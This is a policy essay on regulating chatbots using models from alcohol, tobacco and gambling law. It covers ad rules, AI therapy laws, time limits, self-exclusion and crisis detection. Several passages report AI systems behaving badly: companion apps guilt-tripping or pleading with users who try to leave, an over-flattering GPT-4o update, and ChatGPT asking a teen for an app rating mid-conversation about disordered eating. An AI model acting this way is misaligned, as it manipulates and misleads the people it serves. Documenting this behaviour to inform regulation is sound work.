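The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) prohibits advertisements when someone is in a suicidal crisis, shows significant mental distress or is unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT. It also prohibits them in conversations involving grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship or gambling. The policy bars certain advertisers as well, including dating apps, adult companion apps, debt-settlement firms, and sellers of alcohol, tobacco and betting.

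These exclusions are broader than those in most alcohol codes, but they are voluntary, and OpenAI has revised them seven times since March. In February, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* promised to keep advertisements away from "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April the company stopped excluding medical, legal and financial advice by default. Someone who asks which magnesium tablets are best for sleep may now see an advertisement for supplements, although someone who says that she hasn't slept since her husband died should not see one.

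The company SE Ranking tested 50,006 commercial prompts in July 2026 and found advertisements on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) rightly warns that this figure doesn't show a breach of the rules, because the prompts were shopping questions. SE Ranking didn't test whether the rules protect people in distress.

Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google may place advertisements within its AI search summaries, while Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of them. Meta uses conversations with its AI to choose advertisements on its social media platforms, except in Britain, the EU and South Korea. Meta says it ignores topics such as health, but *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns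 of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how the company will do so.

### Advertising to someone who is confiding

A billboard shows everyone the same message, and the advertiser knows little about who is looking. But a user may tell a chatbot that he has just lost his job, drinks when he is anxious and hasn't told his wife. Advertisers can benefit from this information without reading it if the system matches their products with people in his position.

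*Queering the Audits* (2026) describes a workshop in which four participants looked for harms in an imaginary chatbot that chose advertisements this way. They worried that it would show casino promotions to someone who had disclosed a gambling problem and predatory loans to someone in debt. OpenAI's policy forbids such casino promotions. But approved American lenders may advertise personal loans in ChatGPT, so keeping predatory loans away from people in debt depends on whether the software detects serious hardship in a conversation.

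Software that keeps advertisements out of sensitive conversations will make mistakes. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning, which would be 1.8 million of its present 1.2 billion. If the software missed 2% of them, 36,000 people a week could see an advertisement during such a conversation, assuming they were all on plans with advertising.

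People may also extend their trust in the chatbot to the advertisement below its answer. The risk is greater if a company puts the advertisement inside the answer. Brian Jay Tang and colleagues tested such advertisements in *Ads that talk back*, a 2025 experiment that *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and preferred the answers that contained hidden ones. Regulators should therefore require companies to keep advertisements separate from answers, as OpenAI does.

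Outsiders can't easily check how well a company follows its rules, because only the user sees the advertisement beneath a private conversation, whereas anyone can photograph a casino's billboard outside a school. A regulator could test the system with invented users who describe grief, debt or addiction, and require the company to record which advertisements it showed on which kinds of topic.

According to Henry's *AI chatbots and mental health*, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, proposed in April 2026 that Congress limit advertising in chatbots. The AMA wants Congress to strongly discourage advertising in chatbots that offer mental health support, and prohibit it in any chatbot that is talking to a minor. Elsewhere, advertisements should be clearly recognisable as advertisements. The AMA also says that companies should not share users'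 information with outside trackers or advertisers, and that payments should not influence a chatbot's advice.

The rule on minors is clear enough to enforce, apart from the errors in age checks. The rule on mental health support is less clear, because ChatGPT offers such support to millions of people although OpenAI doesn't sell it as a mental health product. Utah faced the same difficulty in 2025, when it forbade mental health chatbots to use what people type to target advertisements at them. It would be simpler to ban advertising in any conversation about the user's own distress, whatever the chatbot is for. OpenAI's policy already comes close to this, so a law would cost the company little, and it would stop OpenAI from changing its mind. (Messages that a chatbot sends to draw users back are also a kind of advertising, but they belong with rules on design.)

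### Claims of lower risk and claims of therapy

Cigarette companies sold "light" and "low-tar" cigarettes for decades to smokers worried about their health. The cigarettes produced less tar in a testing machine because tiny holes in the filter let in air, but smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled more deeply, and so took in about as much tar as before. McHardy (2021), in *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, calls this marketing a lie that should make governments doubt the industry's newer promises.

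In 2009 the US Congress banned such descriptions and required tobacco companies to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before claiming that a product is less harmful. The company has to show that the product reduces harm as people actually use it, and that the claim would benefit the population as a whole, including people who don't smoke yet. Swedish Match applied in 2014 to make this claim about its snus, a tobacco pouch that users place under the lip, and got permission in 2019. During those five years it couldn't tell American smokers that snus is less harmful than cigarettes, which was true and might have helped them.

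States have been stricter about AI therapy, since most of their laws don't let a company get permission by proving its claim. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws on mental health chatbots, in addition to the laws on companion chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

State "bans" on AI therapy differ in what they prohibit. Nevada forbids companies to represent that an AI system can provide mental health care. Illinois goes further and forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, though therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Ibarra (2026) reports in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* that California state senator Steve Padilla wrote a bill to draw a similar distinction. Colorado also stops chatbots from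 posing as other professionals, such as dietitians and lawyers.

A ban on chatbots posing as licensed therapists is easy to defend, because users who believe the claim may think someone with training and legal duties is responsible for the advice. Banning AI therapy altogether is harder to defend, because it would also keep out a chatbot that had been shown to work. Therabot's trial, which compared it with a waiting list, isn't enough evidence to justify selling it as a treatment, but a state that bans the whole category gives companies no reason to run a better trial.

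### When software becomes a medical device

American law already has a procedure for proving that a treatment works. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. The FDA judges intent mainly from the company's labels and advertisements, though it can also consider the product's design. The maker of a new moderate-risk device must usually show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. If no similar device exists, the FDA reviews the device as a new type. High-risk devices generally need clinical trials.

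Wellness products do not go through this review. In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also does not review other low-risk products that make only general claims, for example about relaxation, sleep or managing stress. An app that claims to "help you unwind" is therefore a wellness product, while one that claims to "treat anxiety disorder" is a device, even if both hold the same conversations.

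The FDA has cleared a few apps for mental illness, including Rejoyn, a program of fixed exercises and lessons that it cleared in 2024 as an addition to antidepressants. When the agency's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health, it had not authorised any mental health device that used the technology. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, used mostly replies that people had written in advance. It had closed its app that summer, and its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. Its users could then turn to ChatGPT, for which OpenAI had never sought FDA authorisation.

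### A chatbot that claims nothing

The easiest way for a company to avoid most of these rules is to make no claims about health. Suppose a woman with depression talks to ChatGPT every night for three months. It asks how she slept, suggests exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy and gives an opinion on her medication. OpenAI has never told her that this is therapy. Whether a rule applies depends on whether it is triggered by what the company claims or by what the chatbot does.

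| Rule | What triggers it | Does it cover her conversations? |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada's ban | A claim to provide mental health care | Probably not |
| Illinois's ban | Providing, advertising or offering therapy | Unclear |
| Utah's rules | A claim, or what a reasonable person would believe | Possibly |
| Connecticut's ban, for minors | A foreseeable ability to offer mental health services | No, but perhaps if she were 16 |
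| FDA device law | The maker's intention, mainly from its claims | Probably not |
| The AMA's proposal | What the software does | Yes |

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 AI models on the same clinical information and found that they recommended mental health treatments when asked. The models mostly recommended treatments they also rated highly, but their advice changed with who was asking and how the question was framed, so a clinician and a patient could get different recommendations for the same case.

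John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), wrote that a chatbot's regulatory status should depend on "the function of the technology" and not only on marketing (*AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*). Under the AMA's proposal, a chatbot that diagnosed or treated mental illness would need FDA review even if it carried a disclaimer (Medical Economics, *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots*, 2026). The AMA also wants the FDA to clarify which AI products count as wellness products.

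A company that knows from its own data that people use its chatbot for therapy shouldn't escape responsibility with a disclaimer. But a test based purely on function would classify almost every assistant as a medical device, since almost any of them will discuss depression if someone asks. Whyte's *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait* says that a chatbot should not even "suggest conditions such as anxiety or depression". That would stop it from telling a man who has felt hopeless for two months that he may be depressed and should see a doctor.

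A better rule would apply to particular acts. A law could forbid unapproved chatbots from telling users that they have a mental illness, advising them to start or stop a prescription drug, or running a course of treatment over several weeks. The chatbots could still explain what depression is and encourage someone to get help. A regulator could test for the forbidden acts without deciding whether the product is a therapist. Legislators would also have to resist exemptions for popular products. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that companies have sought such exemptions in state chatbot laws.

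Rules that depend on claims also reward companies for not making them. A company that calls its chatbot a treatment faces years of review or a ban, while one that offers the same conversations without that claim faces neither. If legislators leave this loophole open, the chatbots people use for therapy will tend to be ones that nobody has tested for that purpose.

### Approval before sale

A Brookings essay argues for treating AI companions as a threat to public health instead of as ordinary technology. It points out that new drugs take about nine years to reach the market and medical devices about seven, while companies can release a companion without anyone's approval. The essay uses this contrast to defend banning companions for minors and removing addictive features. Taken further, the comparison would mean that every companion needed approval before release, even if its maker claimed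 no health benefit.

Drug approval is an awkward model for companion chatbots, because a drug company has to show that its product works against an illness, and a chatbot that promises only company doesn't claim to treat one. Tobacco regulation is a closer model. Since 2009, a company that wants to sell a new tobacco product in the United States has generally had to show the FDA either that it is much like an existing one or that selling it is appropriate for protecting public health. For a new type of product, the agency weighs the benefit to smokers who might switch against the harm to people who might start. A regulator could similarly weigh how much a companion chatbot helps lonely adults against how much it draws other people away from their friends.

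Requiring approval before sale has not worked well for tobacco products. The FDA has refused applications for millions of vaping products and authorised only a few dozen, yet American shops have kept selling unauthorised ones. Unapproved AI companions would be even easier to get, since people can download a model and give it a personality themselves.

Approval also depends on the product staying the same, but a chatbot may change several times a year. The FDA partly solves this for medical software by letting companies get approval in advance for a plan of future changes. This approach suits small, predictable updates better than a new model that talks to users differently.

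Given the evidence of harm, a seven-year review would be disproportionate, but a shorter trial before release would be reasonable. Kirk and colleagues needed only four weeks to show that warmer chatbots increased attachment. A regulator could require a similar trial before a company releases a companion chatbot or makes an existing one much warmer, and refuse permission if users became more attached but no better off.

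## Limits on time, spending and product design

A government can allow a product but regulate its design so that people use less at a time, use it more slowly or can stop more easily. Gambling regulators have written most of these rules, because slot machines and betting sites run on software, and a regulator can specify how software must behave. California, New York and Connecticut have begun to write similar rules for chatbots.

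### Smaller and slower bets

A slot player's average loss is the stake times the number of spins times the share of stakes the operator keeps. At £5 a spin, with a spin every 2.5 seconds and an operator that keeps 5%, the player loses 5 × 1,440 × 0.05 = £360 an hour. Lowering the stake, the number of spins or the operator's share lowers the loss.

Britain has limited both the stake and the speed of play. In 2019 it cut the maximum stake on betting-shop roulette machines from £100 to £2. In 2021 it required each online slot spin to last at least 2.5 seconds and banned autoplay, which keeps placing bets without the player pressing anything. In 2025 it capped stakes on online slots at £5, or £2 for players under 25. A 22-year-old who bets the maximum at top speed now loses an average of £144 an hour, again assuming that the game keeps 5% of the money staked.

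The evidence is better for stake caps than for slower play. In a 2005 study, Louise Sharpe and colleagues altered gambling machines in Sydney clubs and hotels and observed 779 players. When the maximum bet was A$1 instead of A$10, people lost less and played for less time. Slower reels made little difference. A 2018 review by Andrew Harris and Mark Griffiths found more support for slowing games down. Fast games generally led to more bets and made it harder to stop, especially for problem gamblers. Britain's Gambling Commission reported that its 2021 rules had made play less intense and that customers had not raised their stakes to compensate, but its evaluation had no comparison group.

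### Limits that gamblers choose and limits they can't avoid

A deposit limit caps how much a customer can pay into a betting account in a day, week or month. In Britain, customers set their own limits. A reduction takes effect immediately, but an increase takes at least 24 hours, so that someone chasing losses can't raise the limit on impulse.

In trials, limits that gamblers set for themselves have been disappointing. Ekaterina Ivanova and colleagues randomly prompted some of 4,328 Finnish online slot players to set a deposit limit. Prompted players were much more likely to set one, but as a group they lost about as much money over the next three months as unprompted players. A limit has no effect if it is far above what someone would have spent without it, and companies can encourage high limits through the amounts they suggest. When the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company,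 removed very high amounts from a menu of suggested limits, customers chose limits almost half as large.

Some governments therefore set the limit themselves. Germany has capped deposits at €1,000 a month across all licensed sites since 2021, with exceptions for customers who can show they can afford more. A central database adds up each person's deposits, so a gambler can't deposit €1,000 with each of ten companies. But unlicensed sites don't report to the database, and estimates of how many Germans use them vary widely.

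Norway provides the best evidence for a compulsory approach. It removed all slot machines in 2007 and later brought in state-run machines with compulsory loss limits and breaks. Ingeborg Lund surveyed gamblers before and after the removal and found less gambling and fewer gambling problems, with little sign that people had switched to illegal games. Her study did not test the limits on the new machines.

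### Self-exclusion from gambling

In a self-exclusion scheme, a person asks to be barred and the seller must comply. One request to GAMSTOP, Britain's online scheme, bars the person from every licensed gambling site for six months, a year or five years. They can't cancel early, and the bar stays in place after the period ends until they ask for it to be removed. Licensed sites have had to take part since 2020, and more than half a million people have registered.

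People who exclude themselves from gambling generally report gambling less afterwards, but some would have cut down without the scheme because they had already decided to stop. Many also get round it. In a Swedish survey that Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff's research group published in 2020, 38% of those who had used the national scheme said they had gambled during their exclusion. Even so, a ban that holds for most people is useful to someone who knows their resolve will weaken.

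### Closing hours and flavours

Closing hours limit alcohol sales at the times when drinking does the most harm. In 2008 the authorities in Newcastle, Australia, made pubs in the city centre close at about 3 a.m. instead of 5 a.m. Kypros Kypri and colleagues found that night-time assaults fell by 37% relative to a nearby district that kept its hours.

Flavour bans make a product less attractive to beginners. The United States banned flavoured cigarettes in 2009 but exempted menthol. Charles Courtemanche and colleagues estimated that the ban cut the chance that a teenager smoked by 17%, but teenagers' use of cigars and pipes, which could still be flavoured, rose. A chatbot's flirtatious or adoring manner is comparable to a flavour, and the American result suggests that if a ban on it covered only companion apps, some teenagers would switch to assistants that were still allowed to flirt.

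### What the companion apps contain

Chatbots have counterparts to most of these gambling features. Notifications bring people back, login rewards encourage them to return every day, and virtual money hides how much they spend. A companion chatbot that pleads with users not to leave makes it harder to stop, much as autoplay does.

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, looked for such features in five popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script in each app, creating an account, exploring the free features, buying virtual money and a subscription, and then cancelling the subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what the app would send. Two team members independently annotated recordings of most of this.

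They recorded 276 "dark patterns", which they define as interfaces that steer the user's choices or information to benefit the company at the user's expense. Of these, 87 involved false, missing or unclear information, 100 involved the way the app presented choices, and 89 fitted neither group. An example of the second group is a large button to subscribe beside a tiny cross to decline. Most of the 276 involved money. All five apps used virtual currency. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave daily rewards and had levels that users reached by doing more with a character, and some levels unlocked greater "intimacy". Linky also had slot-machine games and sent dozens of notifications a day, which users could stop only by changing at least four settings.

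The totals don't show which app is worst, because an app with more screens gives annotators more to mark. They also don't show how users respond. But a regulator can object to a hidden cancellation button without an experiment on its effects, and Rauh and colleagues argue that authorities could act against much of what the annotators marked under existing consumer protection law.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

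In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They ran this test 200 times on each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative.

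| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five was 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics were to claim that the companion would suffer, to hint that the user would miss out on something, and to role-play the companion physically holding the user back. Flourish is a wellness app from a company with a legally stated public purpose, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion can operate without these tactics.

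To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. Those who read "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed another 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite one. The researchers also examined messages from some of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of them said again that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings.

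An extra 82 seconds is not much harm. The comparison also favored the hypothesis, because the polite farewell closed the conversation while the other replies invited an answer. An innocent question might also have kept people longer. Still, curiosity and anger partly explained why people stayed, and enjoyment did not. That fits the gap between wanting and liking that Kirk and colleagues found over a month.

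Replies that promised "one more thing" kept people talking longest and annoyed very few of them. A company that tests replies by measuring time spent and complaints would therefore tend to keep using them. A ban limited to guilt and threats would not cover them.

### California's limits, assessments and audits

California's new chatbot law, SB 1119, directly limits use. An earlier law required periodic reminders to take a break, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). SB 1119 is named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his death in 2025. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

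From 1 July 2027, a companion chatbot open to minors must by default stop after one hour of continuous use and after two hours in a day, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). It must also switch off notifications and the memory that carries personal details from one conversation to the next. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, expressing romantic interest in a child, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, or using "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

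The law also uses methods from product safety regulation. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, the operator must assess the risks to children, explain how it tested for them and record what it did to reduce them. An independent auditor must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. The lead auditor signs the findings under penalty of perjury, but the public sees only a summary.

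Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from the audits until 2032. All companion apps together were on course for only $120 million in revenue in 2025, according to a news report that Rauh and colleagues cite. The audits will therefore apply mainly to makers of general-purpose assistants, while the apps with slot-machine games and pleading characters may be exempt for years. The exemption should depend on how many children use a product, because a small company can have millions of young users.

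### New York's list and Connecticut's test

New York instead restricts specific features. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires chatbot operators to withhold twelve "unsafe" features from each user in the state until they have established that the user is an adult. These features include sexual content, flattery, personal opinions, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, encouragement of self-harm, secrecy or isolation, suggestions that the chatbot is human or has feelings, and claims of a personal relationship. The law covers almost any chatbot that adapts its answers over a conversation, which probably includes ChatGPT.

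One item bars the chatbot from using personal information, including about mental health, that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This would stop a companion from exploiting old confidences, but it could backfire. If a girl mentions suicide on Monday and asks on Tuesday how many painkillers are dangerous, the chatbot apparently is not allowed to connect the two. California's law avoids this problem because its limits on memory exempt information necessary for a child's safety.

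Connecticut forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, among other things (DLA Piper, 2026). Tobey and colleagues contrast this with laws in other states, which mostly require reasonable measures to prevent such replies.

| | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
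| Main rule | Take reasonable measures against harmful replies | Don't provide the listed features | Don't offer a companion that is foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| In force | July 2027 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Highest penalty | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation | $25,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation |

Read literally, Connecticut's test may be impossible to pass. Suppose a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one conversation in a million, and minors have 5 million conversations with it a day. The company can then foresee that this will happen about five times a day. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar test, fearing that it would amount to a ban on minors using these products (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025).

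The test works better for features that a company builds on purpose. Connecticut also bars companions that use "variable ratio or variable interval reinforcement schedules" to maximise the time people spend, according to PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*. These schedules give rewards after an unpredictable number of actions or length of time, as slot machines do. A company knows whether it has programmed a character to send a rare photo after a random number of messages, and an inspector can check the code to find out, whereas nobody can rule out one bad sentence by inspecting a language model's code.

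### Whether time and money are the right things to limit

Time is a convenient measure because software can count it exactly. For gambling, it also tracks harm fairly well, since gamblers lose more money on average with each extra hour. It is a less reliable measure of harm for chatbots, because a user may spend an hour on a history essay, a computer program or a conversation about wanting to die.

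A time limit also does not prevent harm that takes very little time. The warm chatbots that Kirk and colleagues tested increased attachment with at most 200 minutes of use over four weeks, a period in which California's default would allow 56 hours. The limit could also interrupt useful work. A 17-year-old who spends an afternoon on a science project with ChatGPT could reach the daily limit before finishing, and could not extend it unless a parent had linked an account.

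The one-hour limit on continuous use is easier to justify. Safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer, and a pause gives someone caught up in a strange idea a chance to talk to somebody else. But the law doesn't set a minimum length for the pause. Such a limit would do more good if the chatbot started the next conversation without the earlier one in its working memory, since that would interrupt the loop of the chatbot and user reinforcing each other.

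Experience elsewhere suggests that limits fail when users can easily dismiss them or move to another product. In 2023, TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of an hour a day but let them continue by typing a passcode. Internal documents later made public in a lawsuit showed that average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. California prevents this by leaving the setting to parents. Meta must also now apply some time limits under a court order. But California's two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a teenager with accounts at three companies gets six hours in total.

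Closing hours would protect sleep, which teenagers on Reddit say they lose to Character.AI. But users would also lose access to the chatbot when friends are asleep and clinics are shut. Switching off only role play and notifications at night would protect sleep with less risk, because a plain assistant would still be available.

Spending limits are simpler but matter less. Most assistants are free or charge a flat monthly fee, so users can't run up losses. Companion apps that sell virtual money for gifts, photos and prize draws are more like betting sites. A regulator could require these apps to show prices in real money and to set a low monthly cap by default. The Finnish trial suggests that such a cap would do more than inviting users to choose their own.

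### Defining and measuring flattery

New York bans "flattery or sycophancy" with no qualification, while California bans only excessive flattery. Under either rule, a company must decide how much its chatbot may praise a 13-year-old's first poem. A company that fears a $25,000 penalty for each compliment may make its chatbot cold to children who need encouragement. California's rule will change nothing if each company can decide for itself what "excessive" means. Connecticut has a similar problem with "inappropriate emotional dependence", which Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* identifies as one of the measure's vague terms.

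An auditor can test a chatbot for flattery without judging single compliments, by changing something that shouldn't affect the answer. One test submits the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compares the marks. Another describes a quarrel from each side in turn, and if the chatbot tells both people they were right, it is flattering at least one of them. Researchers already use these methods and also compare chatbots' responses with people's. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that eleven AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did.

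A law could then set a numerical limit on, for example, the gap between the marks a chatbot gives to a user's own essay and to a stranger's. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the £5 limit on gambling stakes. The regulator would have to keep the test questions secret and change them often, or companies would train their chatbots to pass. It would also have to test long conversations, since flattery may build up slowly.

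Companies can't be relied on to notice the problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. Some of its testers had felt that something was off, but users in early trials liked the new version, and OpenAI didn't test specifically for sycophancy before release.

Emotional manipulation is harder to define, because a friend may also say "don't go yet". Rauh and colleagues disagreed twice as often as usual about features that fitted none of their prepared categories, often over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The two people who judged chatbots' replies to users' goodbyes agreed almost perfectly, probably because they were looking for six defined tactics at one specific moment.

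Legislators could copy that approach with a rule for how chatbots respond when users leave. A chatbot could reply to a clear goodbye only once, without a question, a plea or a promise of something more. The rule would need an exception for a goodbye that sounds like a suicide note. An auditor could test compliance with simulated users, but would need a large sample. If a chatbot broke the rule 1% of the time, an audit of 200 goodbyes would still have about a 13% chance of finding no violations (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 goodbyes without a violation. A company with an automated system could provide that many in a day.

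### A self-exclusion scheme for chatbots

Someone who keeps returning to a companion at 2 a.m. and regrets it each morning might welcome a chatbot version of GAMSTOP. Deleting the app is a poor substitute because the user can reinstall it in a minute, and the companion may discourage them from leaving. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame about abandoning their companions. When Rauh and colleagues told Nomi they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, it replied "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss them.

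A single company could already offer self-exclusion by locking an account for a period the user chooses, with no way to reverse it early. That would help people attached to one particular character, because they can't find that character anywhere else. It would do less for people who would settle for a companion on another app. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025.

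A self-exclusion scheme across companies would need a law requiring all of them to join and a reliable way to recognise people who have excluded themselves. A chatbot company may know only a user's email address, which anyone can replace in minutes. Requiring proof of identity would burden every user so that a few could exclude themselves. Apple and Google could instead apply the exclusion to a person's app-store account, which would block companion apps on the phone without a new identity check. The person could still use websites or run models on their own computer, but the scheme only needs to slow them down, because they have asked to be stopped.

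Any central register would also be a list of people who consider themselves too attached to a machine. Companies should be able to check only whether a particular person has opted out, and should be allowed to use the answer only to apply the opt-out, not for other purposes such as advertising.

The hardest choice is what to exclude people from. A gambler can stop betting altogether, but an office worker may need ChatGPT for work. The scheme should therefore bar people from companion apps and switch off the companion-like features of assistants, including romantic role play, a persistent persona and messages that start a conversation. People could still use the assistant for tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. Enforcement would be difficult because a determined user can get an ordinary assistant to act affectionately, so the company would have to train a version that politely declines such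 requests.

Leaving a companion chatbot can also hurt the user. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) analysed discussions in five online communities of companion users and found that people's reactions to losing a companion depended partly on who had ended the relationship and whether the loss seemed final. No major platform had designed an ending for these relationships. A self-exclusion scheme could offer one, with a short farewell that the user can read in advance, a choice between pausing and deleting the character, and a helpline number. Knox and colleagues mention that some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, found a partner and moved away instead of dying, which may have been easier on their owners.

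## Duties to notice users in trouble and respond

Self-exclusion helps only people who realise they are in trouble and ask to be stopped. Some sellers must also look out for customers who haven't asked. Bars may have to refuse to serve drunk customers, and British betting companies must watch for signs of harm and step in. The state chatbot laws similarly require crisis protocols for suicide and self-harm.

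### Bars that serve drunk customers

In England, bar staff commit an offence if they knowingly sell alcohol to someone who is drunk. Most American states also forbid such sales, and many have dram shop laws, which let people injured by a drunk customer sue the bar. If a customer drives home drunk and hits a cyclist, the bar can lose far more than it earned from his last few drinks. Veda Rammohan and colleagues reviewed the research in 2011 and found that road deaths involving alcohol typically fell by about 6% where bars faced this liability. Some of those states may have been getting tougher on drink-driving in other ways at the same time.

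Staff often serve drunk customers despite their duty to refuse, because a refusal loses a sale and may start a fight. In a study published in 1994, James McKnight and Fredrick Streff sent actors who pretended to be drunk into bars and restaurants in Washtenaw County, Michigan. Staff refused to serve them only 17.5% of the time. After the police began checking on bars, the refusal rate rose to 54%, then fell to 41%. The share of arrested drunk drivers who had come from a bar or restaurant fell from 32% to 23%.

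### Betting companies that watch their customers

A bartender has to judge customers by eye, but an online betting company has a record of every bet. The Gambling Commission's *3.4.3*, a rule that binds most British online betting companies, requires them to monitor customers from the moment the customer opens an account. Companies must look at spending, time spent gambling and what customers tell staff, among other signs, and respond more firmly as the signs get stronger, closing the account if necessary. When the signs are strong, the company must stop marketing to the customer and act automatically, but a person must review each case and the customer can contest the decision. The company must also check whether its interventions change customers' behaviour.

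The best evidence that contacting gamblers helps comes from Norway. Jakob Jonsson and colleagues randomly assigned the highest-spending 0.5% of customers of Norsk Tipping, the state-owned operator, to receive a phone call about their gambling, a letter or no contact. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses (calculated from what people staked) fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the no-contact group.

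A private company that makes that call may lose one of its best customers, a loss that a state monopoly can afford. The Gambling Commission found one British operator that took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers in its VIP scheme. In 2023 the William Hill group agreed to pay £19.2 million for failures that included letting a new customer spend £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The Commission's *Social responsibility* (2021) appeals to operators' self-interest by telling them that if they step in early with a customer, "you will retain them as a customer". That may be true of someone who would otherwise have quit gambling altogether, but not of someone who would have gone on losing for years.

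### Why the duty suits chatbots

Bartenders infer drunkenness from slurred speech, and betting companies infer distress from deposits, but a chatbot's user may write that she wants to die. The company's software already processes every message, at any hour, and can respond in the same conversation at almost no cost. Sometimes nobody else has the chance to respond. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

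The conflict of interest is also weaker for general-purpose assistants than for betting companies, because a suicidal person on a flat monthly subscription brings in no more money than any other subscriber. The conflict is stronger for companion apps that sell gifts, but even an assistant's maker wants people to keep using it. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a test by an arm of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, found that ChatGPT asked a supposed teenager to rate it on the App Store an hour into a conversation about disordered eating.

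A chatbot company lacks some information a clinician would want. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, explains that past attempts and self-harm are the strongest predictors of suicide, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. People also hint at suicidal thoughts, and a remark about being a burden to everyone is harder for software to detect than an explicit statement like "I want to kill myself."

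### Detection and false alarms

A crisis protocol starts with detection. As with age estimation, software typically produces a score and acts when the score passes a threshold. Most alarms are likely to be false, because so few users are planning suicide in any given week.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, or about 1,500 in every million. Suppose a detector finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

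- True alarms: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- False alarms: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985
- Share of alarms that are right: 1,350 ÷ 11,335 ≈ 12%

The detector also misses 150 of the 1,500. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others, about 57% of its alarms would be right, but with a threshold that strict it would probably miss more of the 1,500.

Even when an alarm is true, the person will probably not die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will kill themselves over the next couple of years. If that held for the 1,350, between 40 and 54 would die, or fewer than one in 200 of all the people flagged.

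Novelists and nursing students set off false alarms, but so do people grieving for someone who died by suicide and people who feel hopeless but haven't made a suicide plan. Many of them would welcome a kind question. The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm that response would do if the alarm were false.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Acceptable if 12% of alarms are right? |
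|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the user is thinking of suicide | A moment's awkwardness | Yes |
| Show a helpline number | Slight annoyance, more if it keeps happening | Yes |
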